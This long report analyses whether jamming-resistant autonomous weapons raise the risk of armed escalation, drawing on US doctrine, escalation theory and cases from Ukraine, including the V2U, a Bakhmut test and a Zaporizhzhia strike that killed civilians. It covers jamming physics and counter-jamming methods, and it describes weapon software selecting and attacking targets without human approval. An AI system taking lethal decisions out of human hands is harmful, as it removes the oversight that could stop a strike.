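# Autonomous weapons built for jamming and the risk of armed escalation

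## What jamming, autonomy and escalation mean

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Militaries have had a few such weapons for decades. Interest in them grew as armed drones spread, because most drones depend on a radio link to their operator, and an enemy can block that link with radio interference (jamming). A drone that can finish its attack alone keeps working after the link fails. This worries people who study how wars begin and spread, because nobody can intervene in the last minutes before a strike once the link is lost.

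Suppose a drone with a warhead loses the link to its operator two kilometres from an ammunition depot. In another city, negotiators from the two governments are discussing a halt to the fighting, and one has just promised that no more strikes are coming. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone could reach the depot in 72 seconds. It now follows its lost-link behaviour, an instruction that someone loaded before take-off. Depending on that instruction, it may turn back, circle and wait for the signal, carry on to the depot or, in some designs, look for something to attack.

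The operator, the general and the minister at the talks can no longer change that instruction, because a recall (an order that stops a weapon after launch and before it strikes) would have to travel over the same dead link. If the signal comes back within the minute, the operator regains the choice. Otherwise, the last people with any say were the ones who picked the setting, perhaps days earlier and without knowing there would be talks. Analysts disagree about how much this matters for war and peace, partly because they use the terms loosely.

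### How jamming breaks a link, and the answers to it

The receiver on a drone has to pick the operator's signal out of everything else that arrives on the same frequency. A jammer transmits noise on that frequency until the receiver cannot tell commands from noise. It need not be a powerful machine, because geometry favours it. In open air, radio power falls with roughly the square of distance, so for similar antennas the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is

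J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the operator, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the drone. With the operator 10 kilometres behind and the jammer 2 kilometres ahead, a jammer of equal power arrives 25 times as strong as the operator. The ratio worsens as the drone flies on towards a defended target, which is why links tend to fail late in the flight, close to the moment of attack. The video that the drone sends back uses a channel of its own. An enemy who jams that channel at the operator's end leaves the operator blind, even if commands still get through.

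Satellite navigation is even easier to block. The satellites orbit some 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals reach the ground at around 10⁻¹⁶ watts, fainter than the receiver's own electrical noise. Receivers can recover them only by searching for a known coded pattern, and a jammer of a few watts can drown them out over many kilometres. A subtler attack, spoofing, uses counterfeit satellite signals to make the receiver compute a false position. If a drone loses satellite navigation but keeps its link, the operator can steer by camera. If it loses the link but keeps satellite navigation, it can still fly to a set of coordinates, but nobody can see what is there now.

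Engineers can counter jamming in several ways. A radio can hop between frequencies in a pattern shared only with the drone, which forces the jammer either to follow the hops or to spread its power thinly over the whole band. Relay aircraft and directional antennas can strengthen the operator's signal relative to the jammer's. The drone can also do without radio and unwind a thin fibre-optic cable as it flies, which carries commands and video. The cable lets the operator keep control until impact, but its spool adds weight, its length limits the drone's range, and it can snag or break. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons in the American armed forces, exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand and gives wire-guided ones as an example. A hand-flown fibre-optic attack drone seems to fit that exemption.

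The remaining way to counter jamming is onboard autonomy, in which a camera and a processor on the drone recognise terrain or a target and steer. This needs no cable or clear radio channel, so it suits long distances. War on the Rocks, an American publication on national security, has linked the growing importance of autonomous weapons to US preparations for fighting in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Forces in Ukraine use all of these methods. Jamming therefore creates demand for weapons that can withstand it, but only some of those weapons take the decision away from a person.

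### Steering, choosing and starting

The Pentagon's directive sorts weapons by what they do after activation. Its autonomous class includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, if they can select and attack targets without being told to. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Terminal guidance, the onboard software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight, does not make a weapon autonomous if a person picked the target. The Pentagon also counts some homing missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected target is in the seeker's view when it switches on.

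The boundary of a "specific group" is also unclear. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, gives a hard case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is hard to tell whether they are still attacking targets the commander chose or selecting their own. The White House has told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, and *Just Security* wants the new text to settle cases like this one.

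A military can automate three functions separately: steering to a target that a person has chosen, choosing the target, and deciding to start an attack. People arguing about autonomy often fail to distinguish these functions.

| Weapon | Who starts the attack | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone flown by hand | Commander | Operator | Operator |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Commander | Operator | Software |
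| Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars | Commander, at launch | Software | Software |
| Ships on blockade in autonomous mode | Commander sets a rule; an approaching ship triggers it | Software | Software |

Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before it dives, belong in the second row because, according to Just Security, their guidance could pursue a selected target after the connection failed. The Harpy dates from the early 1990s, so weapons that choose their own targets are older than the current wave of AI. The blockade is a thought experiment from *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023), in which a defending state programs unmanned vessels to fire on any foreign craft that comes within a set distance, then leaves them in that mode. People still decide to use force, but they decide conditionally and in advance,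 and the other side's captain determines when the vessels fire.

American doctrine has also begun to change who makes the starting decision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing them. The principles describe an expected shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. These accounts can both be true, because the official was describing current practice rather than the expected shift.

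A weapon's owners may also let it do less than it can. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission unaided, but in a 2023 interview cited by *Just Security*, the company's chief executive said that an operator must still approve each attack. If jamming cuts the link to the drone, the operator can't send that approval, and the unit that owns the drone must accept either a weapon that does not attack under jamming or one that attacks without approval. The US military's rule for this situation has changed. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive, since replaced, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to select no new targets when communications failed.

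### Escalation and its kinds

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. This definition closely follows *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The thresholds are subjective, so an act can escalate a conflict if the enemy regards it as significant, even if the attacker does not and the damage is small. Strategists call escalation vertical when the fighting becomes more intense, for instance through new kinds of weapon or target, and horizontal when it spreads to new places. For this report, it is more useful to distinguish escalation by how it comes about.

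Escalation is deliberate when a government knows its action escalates the conflict. Germany escalated deliberately in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, gambling that this would strangle the British war economy.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not intend the act to escalate the conflict. In 1950, United Nations forces drove into North Korea after officials had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China did, and two more years of war followed. The threshold for Chinese intervention was hard to identify even decades later. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked Beijing, but later work on Chinese records points to the crossing of the 38th parallel, much further south.

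Accidental escalation starts with an unintended act, such as a malfunction or an attack on the wrong place. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

The drone strike on the depot could fall under any of these. If the government let it go ahead to put pressure on the other side in talks, the escalation is deliberate. If a commander chose "carry on" in good faith before anyone had mentioned talks, the escalation may be inadvertent. If the software mistakes a hospital for the depot, the escalation is accidental. The side that was hit cannot easily tell which happened, and it has to decide on a response within hours.

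The kinds of escalation also call for different remedies. RAND recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation and clearer statements of each side's thresholds against inadvertent escalation. To prevent accidental escalation, it recommends managing one's own forces firmly through rules of engagement, training, and effective command and control throughout an operation. Jamming disrupts command and control. Rules and training still apply to a drone without a link, but only as someone programmed them in beforehand. Morgan and colleagues also distrust the familiar image of escalation as a ladder, because people don't climb a ladder by accident. They prefer the image of a steep ravine, where going further down takes less effort than climbing out.

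### Crisis stability, and two questions to keep apart

A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first or fears it will lose the war if it waits. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether two rational players could each fear an attack partly because the other fears one, so that a small initial probability of attack multiplies.

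An example with invented numbers shows how the trap can work. Suppose a government rates the harm from a war it starts at 60, the harm from a war the enemy starts at 100, and the harm from peace at zero. If p is the probability that the enemy is about to attack, the expected harm is 100p from waiting and 60 from striking, so the government strikes when p exceeds 0.6. If a new weapon makes surprise more effective and changes the figures to 40 and 120, the threshold drops to one third. The rival makes the same calculation. Each side knows that the other has become readier to strike, so p rises for both even though neither has become more hostile.

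Weapons that keep working when jammed could raise or lower these figures. Commanders whose drones all depend on a link have reason to use them before the enemy jams them, and a weapon that needs no link eases that pressure. But the same weapon would also make a rival's first strike more effective. The definitions alone are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

Fear of a first strike can also escalate a war that has already begun. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen warned that conventional NATO attacks on Soviet radars and missile submarines might lead Moscow to expect a nuclear first strike and to use its own nuclear weapons before it lost them. Examples of escalation within a war, such as the submarine campaign, the Chinese intervention and the stray bombs on London, are much easier to find than examples of wars that began by accident. The Center for a New American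 Security, a Washington think tank, argues that incidents can escalate a crisis but that few wars in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation (CNAS 2024). The closest example that Morgan and colleagues at RAND offer is the shot at Lexington in 1775, which neither commander ordered and which opened the fighting in the American Revolutionary War, but they add that the shot did not cause the war.

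So a finding about one question does not apply to the other. In a war with thousands of strikes a week, one more strike that nobody could call off may go unnoticed, whereas the same strike between two states at peace would dominate the news. Battlefield experience in Ukraine mostly concerns the first situation, and peacetime shootdowns of surveillance drones mostly concern the second.

There are three competing views of how these weapons affect escalation. The first is that they make it more likely, because people have fewer chances to hesitate, call a weapon back or show restraint. A version of this argument in *The Forge*, an Australian defence publication, also includes the temptation to take risks when no crew is in danger. The second view is that they restrain escalation or change little, because governments still decide whether to fight and because players retaliate less for a lost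 drone than for a lost crew, as the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found in wargames. The third is that the outcome depends on the limits people set before launch, such as the area, the duration, the permitted targets and what the weapon does if it loses its link. The paper in *The Forge* includes remotely controlled drones among its escalatory systems, and Lin-Greenberg's result also concerns remotely controlled aircraft, so neither is direct evidence about a weapon that its own side can no longer reach.

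## What armed drones do when jamming cuts off the operator

Direct evidence of what armed drones do after losing contact with their operators comes almost entirely from the war in Ukraine, where links fail every day. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study by Molloy from the Australian Army's research centre, reports that Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025. Both the Ukrainian and Russian armies now have drones that keep operating after the link fails. What such a drone does next, and how much of that a person chose, depends on the stage the attack has reached.

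### The stages of an attack

At launch, a commander orders the attack and a crew loads the instructions: a route or search area, the kinds of object the software may attack, and what the drone should do if it loses contact with its operator. If the drone carries no radio, the crew cannot change these instructions after launch, and the crew's information about the target starts to go out of date. Russia's V2U, an attack drone that can fly without an operator, can stay in the air for up to an hour at 60 kilometres an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*. By the end of an hour-long flight, the crew's information is at least an hour old.

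Navigation takes up most of the flight. An operator with a working link watches the video, steers around air defences and can redirect the drone. When satellite navigation fails, software on some drones works out their position by comparing the camera's view with stored images of rivers, roads, forests and other features. If the link fails while the drone is navigating, nobody sees an error building up until the drone arrives in the wrong place, occasionally in another country.

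An operator may regain control of a drone once it flies out of a jammed area, provided its instructions were to wait or carry on and not to attack at once. Molloy found that jammers along the front do not cover all the frequencies operators use. Operators worked mainly in two bands in 2023 but have since spread out over a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Some drones connect through Ukrainian mobile-phone networks instead.

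If jamming cuts the link during the search stage, no operator can use the whole scene to judge a target, for example by noticing soldiers in uniform climbing into a civilian van. The drone's software instead compares what the camera sees with patterns it learned from images, which for the V2U reportedly include tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains that this works better for armoured vehicles and howitzers, which look like little else on a battlefield, than for the civilian vehicles in which both armies also move many of their troops. Software would struggle to tell those vehicles from other traffic.

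Selecting a target commits the weapon to one object. In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person makes the selection, often by marking the object on the video. If the link fails after that, the drone can still fly on to an object that a person has at least seen. If the link fails before the operator marks anything, a semi-autonomous weapon has no target and should not attack, while an autonomous weapon picks something that fits its instructions. *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, an early analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, relied on this distinction between human and machine selection. It compared a Russian drone, the KUB-BLA, with a nearly identical Israeli one whose operators pick targets from the video feed, and concluded that the software only held the lock on a target and steered towards it.

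During the final approach, software tracks the target's image and corrects the drone's course. An operator with a link can still steer the drone away if a bus pulls up beside the target. Without a link, the operator cannot stop the attack, and the launching side may never learn what happened. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that nobody can verify what drones on jammed missions saw or targeted, even after the strike. This is slightly overstated, since an army can send another drone to look, but video of a burnt vehicle cannot show what the software had identified it as.

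### Terminal guidance on a target that a person chose

Most drones that keep attacking under jamming use terminal guidance to do so. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Reuters report, describes a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, who struck what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. He said he could not have hit it without the extra guidance. The weapon was semi-autonomous because Mex had chosen the target himself. Ukraine's stated position is that a human must make any decision to strike.

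Mex also said that developers had trained his guidance system on motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he sets a point during the approach, when the drone is two or three kilometres from a car, the software adjusts to the car. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 90 seconds to cover two and a half kilometres. If another car drives into view during that time, the software may select which of the two to treat as the pilot's target.

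Russia has a simpler and much cheaper form of terminal guidance. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a CSIS report (Bondar, 2026), describes the homing system on the Molniya, an attack drone that came out of volunteer workshops and reportedly cost around $300 at first. Once the operator has locked on to a target, the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background. It does not classify the shape, so it would not detect the mistake if the lock slipped from an army truck to a tractor beside it.

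Manufacturers' claims about this technology call for some caution. ZALA Aero, the Russian company that makes the more expensive Lancet, reported that one of its drones had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage told CSIS that the attacking drone's manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's, although the company's report and talk of upgraded neural networks could suggest that software flew the last stretch.

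CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach and hit a target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army needs five to ten ordinary drones for each hit, but fewer than two with autonomous navigation. Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a reasonable radius rather than at an exact point. Still, a gain this large makes it unlikely that either army will go back to drones that depend on a link to the operator for the whole flight.

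### The V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence directorate released its findings on the V2U on 9 June 2025. It had first spotted the drone in September 2024 at an event in the Russian city of Kazan. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reported the claim that the drone could use AI to navigate and strike, but treated it as unverified.

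Bondar concludes from intercepted V2U drones that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems through which an operator could reach them. Examples from October and November had no modem or any other external communication system.

The missing modem shows only that nobody could steer the drone or call it off. A cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates may also have no operator, yet it does not choose its target. The claim that the V2U chooses its own targets rests on software from recovered drones and on eyewitness accounts of their behavior, and outsiders cannot easily check either. In the most striking case, in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission when they detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar takes this as a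 sign that the group selected its own targets.

But V2Us from the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been in contact with the seven and ordered the diversion. According to Calibre Defence, Ukrainian intelligence also says that a person can fly the V2U by video. The drone may therefore not have been cut off from people in the spring, when the clearest report of it picking targets was made. The clearest evidence that it was cut off comes from the autumn. The late-2025 version could probably pick targets while cut off, but how often it searched for a target rather than flying to a fixed point is unknown.

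### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine appears to have gone further at least once. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told *New Scientist* about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. Ten quadcopters flew to a set stretch of the front, switched to what he called Terminator mode, and attacked whatever their software recognised. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

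*Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, from the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, reports that the drones covered three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, during which operators saw no video and could not intervene. The unit later inspected the area with piloted drones and found several dead soldiers and one destroyed truck. Software had chosen these individual targets after people set the place, the time and the rule to attack everything.

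The evidence for this account is thin. Kokhanovskyy was not there, and according to another Ukrainian account, Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, he said that a military unit had run the test. No video of the attack exists. The conclusion that the quadcopters killed the men comes from the later inspection, and artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers on that front. The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed and puts it around mid-2024, but Kokhanovskyy also placed it during a counter-offensive, and Ukraine's large counter-offensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023. Kokhanovskyy makes drones for a living, so he has a commercial interest in the story.

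Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine never used the method more widely because its defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of a strike, though officials were discussing whether to relax the ban. An officer from a drone regiment that had no part in the test told *New Scientist* that his unit always keeps an operator in the loop. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), which relays an article from Ars Technica, notes that drones that attack anything in an area endanger friendly troops and civilians, and that nobody knows how these quadcopters compare with human pilots. The test's result, a few soldiers and one truck from ten drones, is too small to settle that comparison.

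### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. The other accounts rely on Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a *New York Times* investigation. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, explains why Ukrainian investigators thought no human had guided the drone.

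The Molniya drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found small commercial computers inside drones of this type. One was unencrypted, so they could view stored images of the terrain and code that they said showed which kinds of target the software was trained to attack.

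A drone with no antenna and no radio signal is not being controlled by radio, but it might simply be following a fixed course. The code is the only evidence about whether software chose the target, and the descriptions of it come from Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side in the war. The newspaper did not show the remains of the drone that killed the three civilians, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from two other drones.

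Other evidence makes the claim more plausible. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, on a Molniya that had only a camera and a computer. Investigators had previously seen that setup only on the V2U, which Beskrestnov believes Russia is using to train the software.

Retellings of the investigation differ on what people chose and what the software chose. In Meduza's version, an operator programs the drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, and software picks the object to hit there, such as propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* also describes operators sending the drone to a specific station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that people chose the type of object too, by programming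 the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and so selected "a target category, not a victim".

Other accounts give people a smaller role. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says operators sent the drone to the general vicinity of the petrol station, where software identified a precise target. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* says people sent it towards the area and AI reportedly selected the object. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, goes furthest and says the drone selected the station independently.

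All of these versions rely on the same newspaper report, so they don't corroborate each other. The OECD entry is a few lines of AI-generated summary and deserves little weight. Meduza and The Insider follow the investigation most closely, and both report that people chose the station, so that account is the most likely. It is still an inference from wreckage and code, because the investigators never saw the Russian crew's orders.

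How to classify the weapon and who decided to attack the station depend on which account is right. If the crew selected the tanks at that station, the drone was close to semi-autonomous, and people decided to attack a place where civilians buy fuel. If the crew sent it into a district with a list of objects it was permitted to attack, it was autonomous, and the crew may not have known what it would hit. The software did not single out the three people who died in either account. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded short of its target. An operator with a live picture might have steered past the building, or seen the people sheltering there and turned the drone away.

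The Insider also reports Bondar's view that this was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system caused civilian deaths. Bondar's study from three months earlier had linked the V2U to civilian casualties. Both statements can be true if those people were wounded and not killed, but the record is unsettled.

### How common each kind is

Terminal guidance has spread quickly. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones with machine learning that still generally needed some communication with an operator, who identified the target. By November, Ukraine had rolled out dozens of guidance systems, some in thousands of drones, according to Pavlov and Hunder. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for fixed-wing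 drones, which strike supply lines up to about 150 miles behind the front. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone has basic AI functions. Russian forces launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets.

These figures are not enough to calculate reliably what share of Ukraine's attack drones carry guidance systems. Molloy puts the country's production of small piloted attack drones at 4.5 million a year by 2025. If thirty guidance systems were each in 5,000 drones at the end of that year, which is a generous assumption, the total would be 150,000 drones, or about 3 per cent of annual production. The share has probably grown a good deal since, given what Axe describes, but there is no count to confirm it.

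Software that selects its own targets appears to be much rarer. Meduza reports that, until now, armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target an operator had already chosen. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) treats the July strike as a break from that practice. The known cases are the V2U, the Bakhmut test, Ukrainian tests in Crimea, and the Molniyas without antennas that Ukraine says Russia has been testing in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has acknowledged the Crimean tests, and there are no reports of deaths from them.

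The true number could be higher. Analysts learn about these drones mostly from wreckage, and a drone that works as intended destroys much of the evidence when it explodes. Counting launches by model would not help much, because Russia flies some Molniya drones with an operator who marks the target and others apparently without one. Fibre-optic drones also emit no radio signals, so radio silence does not show that a drone is autonomous. Some reports probably overstate the number, since companies advertise autonomy and each side has reason to publicise the other's most alarming weapons.

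### Under water, and outside an existing war

Undersea vehicles lose contact with their operators even without jamming, because sea water absorbs most radio signals within a few metres. Sound carries much further, but it travels at only about 1,500 metres a second and can convey little data, so a message takes ten seconds to cover 15 kilometres and live video over that distance is impractical. A vehicle can come up to receive orders, but it risks being seen. Its owners know before launch that they will be out of touch, perhaps for days, whereas the crew of an aerial drone may expect to keep control and lose it mid-flight. The war in Ukraine offers little evidence about this problem, because most of the naval drones used there travel on the surface and use radio.

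The attacks in Ukraine took place years into a full-scale war, so they could not have started it. The published accounts do not describe either government responding differently because software had picked the target. They also include no case in which a commander or minister wanted to call a drone back and could not because the link was dead, which is what people who fear these weapons in a crisis worry about most. Such cases may have gone unreported, particularly around local truces.

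## The case that these weapons make escalation more likely

No published account describes a crisis that became a war because of an autonomous weapon. People who expect this to happen base their argument on how software, armies and frightened governments have behaved in other settings. They mainly argue that human slowness has been useful, because when a person has to look at a screen, ask a superior and wait for an answer, everyone has time to discover that the alarm was false or that the other side wants to stop.

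Altmann and Sauer (2017) make the argument most fully in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Jürgen Altmann is a physicist and Frank Sauer a political scientist, and both belong to a committee that campaigns for limits on military robots. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, shares many of their worries. Burgess Laird, a defence researcher, applies the argument to the United States and Russia in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). Some supporters of the weapons are uneasy too. Klare (2023) points out in *Assessing the Dangers* that an official American commission that wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster also warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons "potentially risks unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability".

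These writers describe two routes to escalation. Rival machines may react to each other faster than people can intervene, and fear of a faster rival may lead governments to hand decisions to machines or strike early. Three more routes can be inferred from what they write about lost communication links, though none of them argues for these explicitly. An order to stop may not reach the weapon, a defender may have to shoot because jamming no longer works, and jamming may itself cause a weapon to switch to looser rules for opening fire. The three inferred routes have had less scrutiny, but they apply most directly to weapons built to withstand jamming.

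### Machines that outpace people

Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which two states have deployed swarms of armed drones close together. The software on each side has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive. One side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket, and its swarm fires. The other swarm detects a real attack and fires back. By the time an officer understands what is on the screen, both sides have lost weapons and each has a recording of the other shooting. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Scharre called this possibility a "flash war".

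Whether such a clash dies out depends on how many shots each shot provokes. If each shot draws half a shot in reply on average, one mistaken shot leads to a total of two, counting the first. If each draws 0.9, the total is ten. At 1 or above, the exchange may continue until people stop it or the weapons run out of ammunition. Neither military can work out the figure beforehand, because its rival will not let it test the rival's software. Sauer had made this point a year earlier in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, where he wrote that the interaction of two swarms could never be "trained, tested, nor truly foreseen".

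Two booksellers on Amazon produced a loop of this kind in April 2011. One seller's program priced an out-of-print biology textbook slightly below the rival's copy, while the rival's program set its price about 27 per cent above the first seller's. Each change triggered the next, and within weeks the price had reached $23.7 million. Both programs were following their owners' instructions. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

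In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, summarises US regulators' explanation: a program completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and drove prices down. Others have disputed this account. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and independent researchers pointed to several causes. Analysts agree, however, that automated trading at least made the fall worse. Prices began to recover after an exchange's automatic safeguard halted trading in one important contract for five seconds. Regulators later extended such "circuit breakers" to individual shares.

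Writing in Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre observed that a flash war would be more dangerous than a flash crash because battlefields lack circuit breakers. No outside authority can pause the fighting between two armies. Exchanges also cancelled the most absurd trades after the crash, but a strike can't be undone. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggests that armed forces adopt circuit breakers for their AI systems. They could, but a state that pauses its own weapons has to trust its enemy to do the same.

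The analogy between markets and wars is also weaker because trades take milliseconds, whereas weapons have to travel. Scharre himself told 80,000 Hours that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive and that an exchange of salvos could last several hours, long enough for leaders to telephone each other. Leaders would have no such time if two swarms were 500 metres apart, because a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 12 seconds. The flash-war argument is therefore much stronger for weapons at close quarters than for long-range strikes.

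Trading programs are also allowed to trade all day, whereas armed forces at peace seldom let weapons fire without approval. A flash war requires two governments to have both placed weapons within seconds' reach of each other and allowed them to fire at the other side unsupervised. This requirement is the weakest part of the argument. At least 30 countries have defensive systems with automatic modes, but those systems mainly shoot down incoming missiles and shells, which is unlikely to trigger an automated response from the enemy. The loop begins when software fires back at whoever launched the missile. Altmann and Sauer say some advanced systems can already do this.

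People can prevent further mistaken shots even when they are too slow to prevent the first. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for an enemy missile. The operator accepted the misidentification and approved the launch, which killed the aircraft's crew. The army then put its Patriot batteries on standby. Scharre argues that fully autonomous batteries, with nobody able to halt them, could have shot down many more friendly aircraft. A thousand weapons with the same software may all make the same mistake, whereas soldiers tend to make different ones.

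### An order to stop that never arrives

On 17 April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E over Serbia launched a guided weapon at coordinates where headquarters expected a radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's nose sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. Scharre uses this episode to show what a person can contribute after launch. The crew could not have diverted the weapon if the link had been jammed.

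Between governments, the same problem could break a ceasefire. If a drone like the one in the opening example strikes after the shooting was meant to stop, the government it hits may conclude that its rival lied or has lost control of its forces, and retaliate. This scenario is an inference from Scharre's question about whether a weapon that loses communications will halt or carry on attacking. Laird raises a similar concern in his RAND essay, warning that leaders could lose the ability to manage a crisis once fighting moves faster than political decisions. He also fears that if one side eased off to make room for talks, the other side's weapons might treat the lull as an opening to attack. A similar signalling problem came up in a RAND wargame.

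The harm a late strike can do depends partly on how long the weapon lasts. A small drone that runs out of power within an hour can break only the first hour of a ceasefire, and negotiators can allow for that by setting the start a few hours ahead. An undersea vehicle that patrols for days is harder to allow for. Scharre compares a weapon that no longer obeys commands to an accidental minefield, which could complicate operations over a wide area even if it never fired.

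The other side may also decide that the late strike is not a reason to resume fighting. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans about two weeks after their negotiators signed a peace treaty in December 1814, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. The war still ended. But everyone in 1815 knew how slowly orders travelled, and a government that expects its rival to control its forces instantly may be less forgiving.

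*The Forge* gives a harsher example of how people interpret mistakes, and treats it as a case of escalation through error. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Washington called it an accident, while Iran's leaders called it deliberate. But a government can believe an attack was deliberate and still decide against widening a war. The incident deepened the hostility between the two countries, yet Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later.

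### A jammer that no longer stops the drone

Jamming lets a defender respond to a drone without destroying anything. Suppose one country's armed drone approaches another's warship in peacetime. If the drone needs a link to its operator, the ship's crew can jam that link, and the drone may turn for home. Both governments can then ignore the episode. If the drone can operate without the link, jamming has no effect, and the crew must either let the drone come closer or shoot at it.

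Shooting down a drone leaves wreckage, and perhaps video, to which its owners may feel obliged to respond. If the ship's captain expects more drones, he may also attack the crewed boat that launched them, causing casualties in an incident that jamming would otherwise have ended.

Altmann and Sauer list jammers among the countermeasures against small drones, and they say elsewhere that a weapon without a communication link is harder to disrupt. It follows that defenders would lose one of their options. None of the authors argues that this loss would make escalation more likely, so that step is an inference.

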